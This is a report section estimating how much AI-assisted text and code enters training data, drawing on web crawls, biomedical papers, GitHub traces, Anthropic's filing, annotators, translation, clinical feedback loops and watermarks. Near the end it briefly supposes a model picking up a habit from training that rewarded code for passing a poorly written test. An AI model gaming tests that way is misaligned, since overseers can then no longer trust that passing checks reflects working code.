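Whether errors fade or grow over the rounds depends partly on the assisted share, α, which AI companies don't publish for their training data. Outsiders can estimate how much AI-assisted work exists in the places where companies collect data. These estimates have risen quickly, but most count any use of AI, from correcting one sentence to generating a page that nobody read before it went online.

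### Web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use heavily for training. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

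The raw output of AI detectors would give a misleading figure, because detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. If a detector flags a fraction s of AI pages and a fraction f of human pages, and the true share of AI pages is π, then

flagged share = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a detector flags 25% of all pages and catches 90% of the AI ones. The true AI share is 23.5% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of human pages, and 27% if it wrongly flags 1%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of wrongly flagged human pages mainly from pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text. They estimated the share of AI text caught from collections of text whose origin was known. They let both rates differ between languages, and let the first also differ between kinds of site. One of their two detectors caught only 15% of AI text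 in languages other than English, so they used it only on pages with some English. Their estimate has a narrow range (22.9% to 24.4%), but it depends on those collections resembling the way people now use AI.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Best-connected sites | 11.6% |
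| Least-connected sites | 27.5% |

A company that favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text than one that takes pages at random.

These figures allow a rough estimate for Claude Opus 5, whose web crawl ran from March 2024 to July 2026, according to Anthropic. If growth was steady within each of the periods that Visokay and colleagues measured, the share of pages with AI text rose from about 7% to 23% during that crawl, and about 14% of pages drawn evenly from the whole period would contain it. The share in the actual training data could be quite different, since Anthropic filters its crawl and adds other data. The 14% figure is also not an estimate of α, because it includes pages that no person checked and counts a page with one AI-edited paragraph as much as a page that AI wrote entirely.

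### Scientific papers

Most new biomedical papers now show signs of AI help. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.2 million open-access papers without classifying individual papers. They used 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT's release and could appear in a paper on any topic.

One such word is "these". From the trend between 2018 and 2022, Holzwarth and colleagues expected it in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, a quarter of abstracts would have to be AI-assisted to explain the rise (0.17/0.67). Since some assisted abstracts don't contain it, the true share must be higher. They therefore looked for sets of words so large that almost every assisted paper would contain at least one of them. With this method, they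 estimated that 89% of full papers had some AI help in December 2025, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

That doesn't mean AI wrote 89% of the text. Among 255-word passages, 68% of those from discussion sections showed signs of AI, compared with 32% of those from methods sections. Across all of 2025, 85% of papers from South Korea showed signs of AI, compared with 28% of those from the UK, which fits the idea that many authors use AI to improve their English.

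Earlier methods gave much lower figures. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimated that about 12% of the world's papers in 2024 were LLM-assisted, based on the surplus of papers containing at least two of eight telltale words. Holzwarth and colleagues put the figure for biomedical papers that year at 52%. Counting the surplus misses assisted papers that lack the chosen words and those that would have contained them anyway. Surveys agree better with the higher estimates. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, for example, more than 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing.

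The newer method will become less reliable over time because nobody knows how people would be writing in 2025 if AI tools didn't exist. Researchers may have picked up words common in AI text by reading it, or may avoid those words so as not to look like AI users. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), a study of more than 600,000 abstracts, found that vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure all began to change differently after 2022, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

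*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) calls the effect on vocabulary negligible because just over a thousand words out of tens of millions changed in frequency. This comparison understates the change, because most of those millions must be rare terms, while "good" and "happen" are among the words that became less common. But a paper can have AI-polished sentences and still report measurements that its authors made and checked, so the share of papers in which a tool could have introduced a factual mistake is probably well below 89%.

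### Public code

AI coding agents often leave traces in a project, such as a settings file or a co-author credit on a commit (a saved set of changes). Researchers have searched GitHub for these traces several times.

| Date of search | Projects | Share with traces of agents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Established projects | 15–19% |
| February 2026 | Established projects | 22–29% |
| April 2026 | Established projects | 26–33% |
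| April 2026 | Projects created since late August 2025 | 72–76% |

The first two rows come from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) and *Agentic Much?* (2026), and the others come from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). Among the projects whose commits Robbes and colleagues compared, the median new project had AI help in close to 30% of its commits, compared with 10% for the median established project. The new projects are not typical of all new code, because each had at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines and bookmarks from ten users, and a great many were tools for AI agents.

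These searches also miss much AI-assisted work. In 12% of the new projects, the only trace in the files was an instruction to leave the agent's files out of the published version. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) combined several kinds of evidence across 180 million repositories and found that each revealed only a fraction of the activity. A search of pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed use of Anthropic's Claude Code, while a search of commits missed nearly all those using OpenAI's Codex.

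Accepted autocomplete suggestions and code pasted from a chatbot usually leave no record of AI use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) tried to recognize such code by its style. The researchers trained a classifier on Python functions that people wrote in 2018 and on AI versions of the same functions. To make the AI versions, they had one model describe each function and another write it again from the description. A function that an AI tool drafted and a programmer half rewrote belongs to neither group, so it is hard to know how the classifier should label it.

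### Anthropic's own code

Anthropic has published internal figures, which do not depend on guessing from traces of AI use. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the filing does not define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes.

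The two figures look odd together. If the amount of code per engineer grew 45-fold and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for engineers to be writing only as much as they did then. So either the true share was far above 90%, or the count includes a lot of code that nobody would call an engineer's own writing.

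Earlier figures also depended on what was counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's code at the time, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged production code in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter is probably partly due to a change in what Anthropic counted.

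None of this shows what Anthropic trains on, because a company can write nearly all its software with Claude and still leave that software out of the training data. The filing describes a more direct connection, in which Claude already helps to generate and process training data, run experiments and carry out safety audits. Anthropic calls this cycle "closing the loop", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as the company's core business plan. So Anthropic's engineers and Claude together provide some of the demonstrations the next model learns from and help decide what goes into its training data, but the filing gives no figure for either role.

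### Paid annotators

Developers pay people online for labels and written answers partly because they want human judgment, but some of those people use AI without saying so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of such workers relied on AI to produce text. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of people on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

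Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked at behaviour instead. In the summer of 2025 they paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. The share of people who showed signs of AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. When they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse.

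These people were answering a survey, so the results are only a hint about annotators who do long, skilled jobs for AI companies. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm who had used AI. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer may look like a person working alone, which might explain part of the gap between 34% and under 10% on the same site. When annotators use AI secretly, the company will record their labels as human, unlike in the AI-assisted rating that some companies arrange.

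### What companies collect and what people can refuse

Close to 100% of the work in the usage-log part of the training data is AI-assisted, because everything in those logs comes from people using an AI tool, so no detector is needed to identify it. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. That analysis was research on usage rather than training, but it gives an idea of how much could be learned from such logs about who edits and who delegates.

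Anthropic and GitHub let individual users opt out of having their sessions used for training, and exclude business customers' sessions. Meta records its US employees at their computers to train AI agents.

Besides code, GitHub logs file names, how users move around a project, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, according to Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that earlier opt-outs still apply, and that GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside AI model providers.

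GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", according to Help Net Security's *GitHub jumps on the bandwagon and will use your data*, but Copilot reads code while someone works on it, and the code it reads can become part of a session log. An opt-out covers only a person's own sessions, so if two friends share a private project and one allows training, parts of the other's code could still enter the data. Programmers who publish code openly have even less control, since anyone can collect it.

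These rules also affect whose habits the next model learns. Companies that pay for business plans keep their sessions out of the logs, so the logs over-represent individuals, including students and hobbyists. If professionals working for a company catch more of the AI's mistakes than these individuals do, the share of mistakes caught will be lower in the logs than in AI-assisted programming as a whole.

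Meta's recordings of its employees could supply some of what finished work leaves out. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software that captures their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of their screens. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Staff called the project dystopian, and RTÉ reports that US employees cannot refuse.

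A recording may show an employee looking up a customer's country before writing a date function. But an internal Meta memo describes a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. As that happens, the recordings will increasingly show people supervising AI rather than doing the job themselves.

### Machine translation

Machine translation had this problem well before chatbots. Developers trained translation systems on web pages that appeared in two languages, and once free translation services existed, many of those pages were machine translations. A system could then train on its own mistakes as though a human translator had written them.

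*Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal and colleagues, 2011) describes a method Google worked on to recognize its own translations. The system chose among nearly equal translations to leave a hidden statistical pattern, so developers could detect and discard its output when they collected new pages. The method could not detect translations from other companies' systems. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson and colleagues, 2024) found that sentences available in many languages tended to have poorer translations, which suggests that machines had made them. In languages with little online text, such translations made up a large share of all the text on the web.

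Professional translators often work by correcting a machine's draft, which makes them an early example of assisted demonstrators. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared these corrected drafts with translations done from scratch and found that the corrected drafts used simpler, more uniform language and stayed closer to the wording of the original. Some features of the machine's drafts therefore survived professional editing, even where the final text contained no mistakes.

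Machine output can also help if developers use it as input. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) had a system translate human-written text, say from French into English, and trained another system to turn the machine's English into the original French. The new system saw some clumsy English as input, but people had written all the French it learned to produce, and its translations improved. This works because the developers know which half of each pair a machine wrote, whereas nobody can later separate the human and machine parts of a paragraph that a person and a chatbot wrote together.

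### Clinical prediction

A medical model that helps patients can make its future training data misleading. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain blood result die without early treatment. A model learns this pattern and flags these patients, doctors treat them early, and only 10% die. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the blood result will look much less dangerous. The new model may stop flagging these patients, and if doctors then stop treating them early, deaths will rise again.

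A model's mistakes can also end up in the records. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If doctors accept 70% of these false alarms and write down the diagnosis, the records will show the disease in about 13% of patients. The next model will then learn from records that label some healthy people as ill.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam et al., 2020) found in simulations that a model could get worse as doctors acted on its imperfect predictions and developers retrained it on the results. Vaid and colleagues (2023) ran simulations based on about 130,000 critical-care admissions at two US health systems. After a single retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the ability to recognize patients who would survive. Introducing one model also damaged another built later for a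 different purpose, because both learned from the same patients' records.

Both studies used simulations, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording each warning and what the doctor did about it. It could also hide the model's advice for a few randomly chosen patients, so that their records would be free of its influence, but this is hard to justify if the advice saves lives. The same remedy is easier in software, where a company could switch off its coding tool for a random one in fifty tasks and keep the results as a comparison.

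### Labels, watermarks and older data

A provenance record that stays attached to each piece of work would be the most direct way to measure α. Some coding agents already add their names to the commits they make. This credit shows that an agent took part, but not whether the programmer rewrote most of its code or never looked at it, and it is lost when someone copies the code into another project. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, warn about the "laundering of provenance", in which readers lose track of where machine-made wording came from. A company does this unintentionally when it publishes a chatbot's paragraph under the company's name.

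A watermark identifies text as AI-generated through its choice of words. In one common kind, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about seven. If watermarked text contains 140, that is nearly six standard deviations above the average, which chance can't plausibly explain. If an editor then replaces half the words, the expected number drops to 120, less than three standard deviations above average. In practice the drop is often larger, because changing one word can also disrupt the pattern in the next few.

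The strength of a watermark could in principle help separate lightly edited text from heavily edited text, which ordinary detectors do badly. A 200-word passage has too much random variation for this to work well, but it might work on average across a large collection. But only someone with the key can check for the watermark, and people can run freely available models without one. Code is also harder to watermark than prose because there are fewer equally good choices for the next word.

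Detectors are more useful for such averages than for judging a single text. Researchers can correct for a detector's error rate across millions of pages, but the same rate may be far too high to decide whether one person used AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report that the question is unsettled.

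Developers could also keep a stock of work from before 2022, which is almost free of chatbot text and gives detectors a human standard for comparison. But this stock contains some machine translation, and it goes out of date. Adding new work from people who agree not to use AI would keep it current, and Xu and Malkin's results suggest that asking people not to use AI may work with some groups. The developer would still have to pay for the new work. Keystroke records can show that a person typed a paragraph, but not where the ideas came from.

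### Tracing a fault to an earlier model

Even a perfect measurement of α would not show what the next model had learned from the assisted work. If a new coding model writes a date function that puts the month first, the function would be the same whether the model learned this from American programmers, from customers who accepted an older tool's suggestion, or from later training that rewarded code for passing a poorly written test.

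*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the watermark, which researchers could detect even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This trace shows that one model learned from another's output, but not that it learned a particular mistake from that output.

To find the source of the mistake, a company could train two copies of the new model, one on all the data and one without the code that shows traces of AI. If only the first copy put the month first, the AI-assisted code would be the likely cause. Training both copies would be very expensive for a large model, and because unlabelled AI code would remain in both datasets, finding the mistake in both copies would not rule out AI code as the cause. Cursor traced Composer's broken commands to its training because it kept the logs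 and retrained the model every few hours. With public code, a year or more may pass between a programmer accepting a suggestion and a later model repeating it, and by then neither the programmer nor the company may have any record that the code came from an AI tool.
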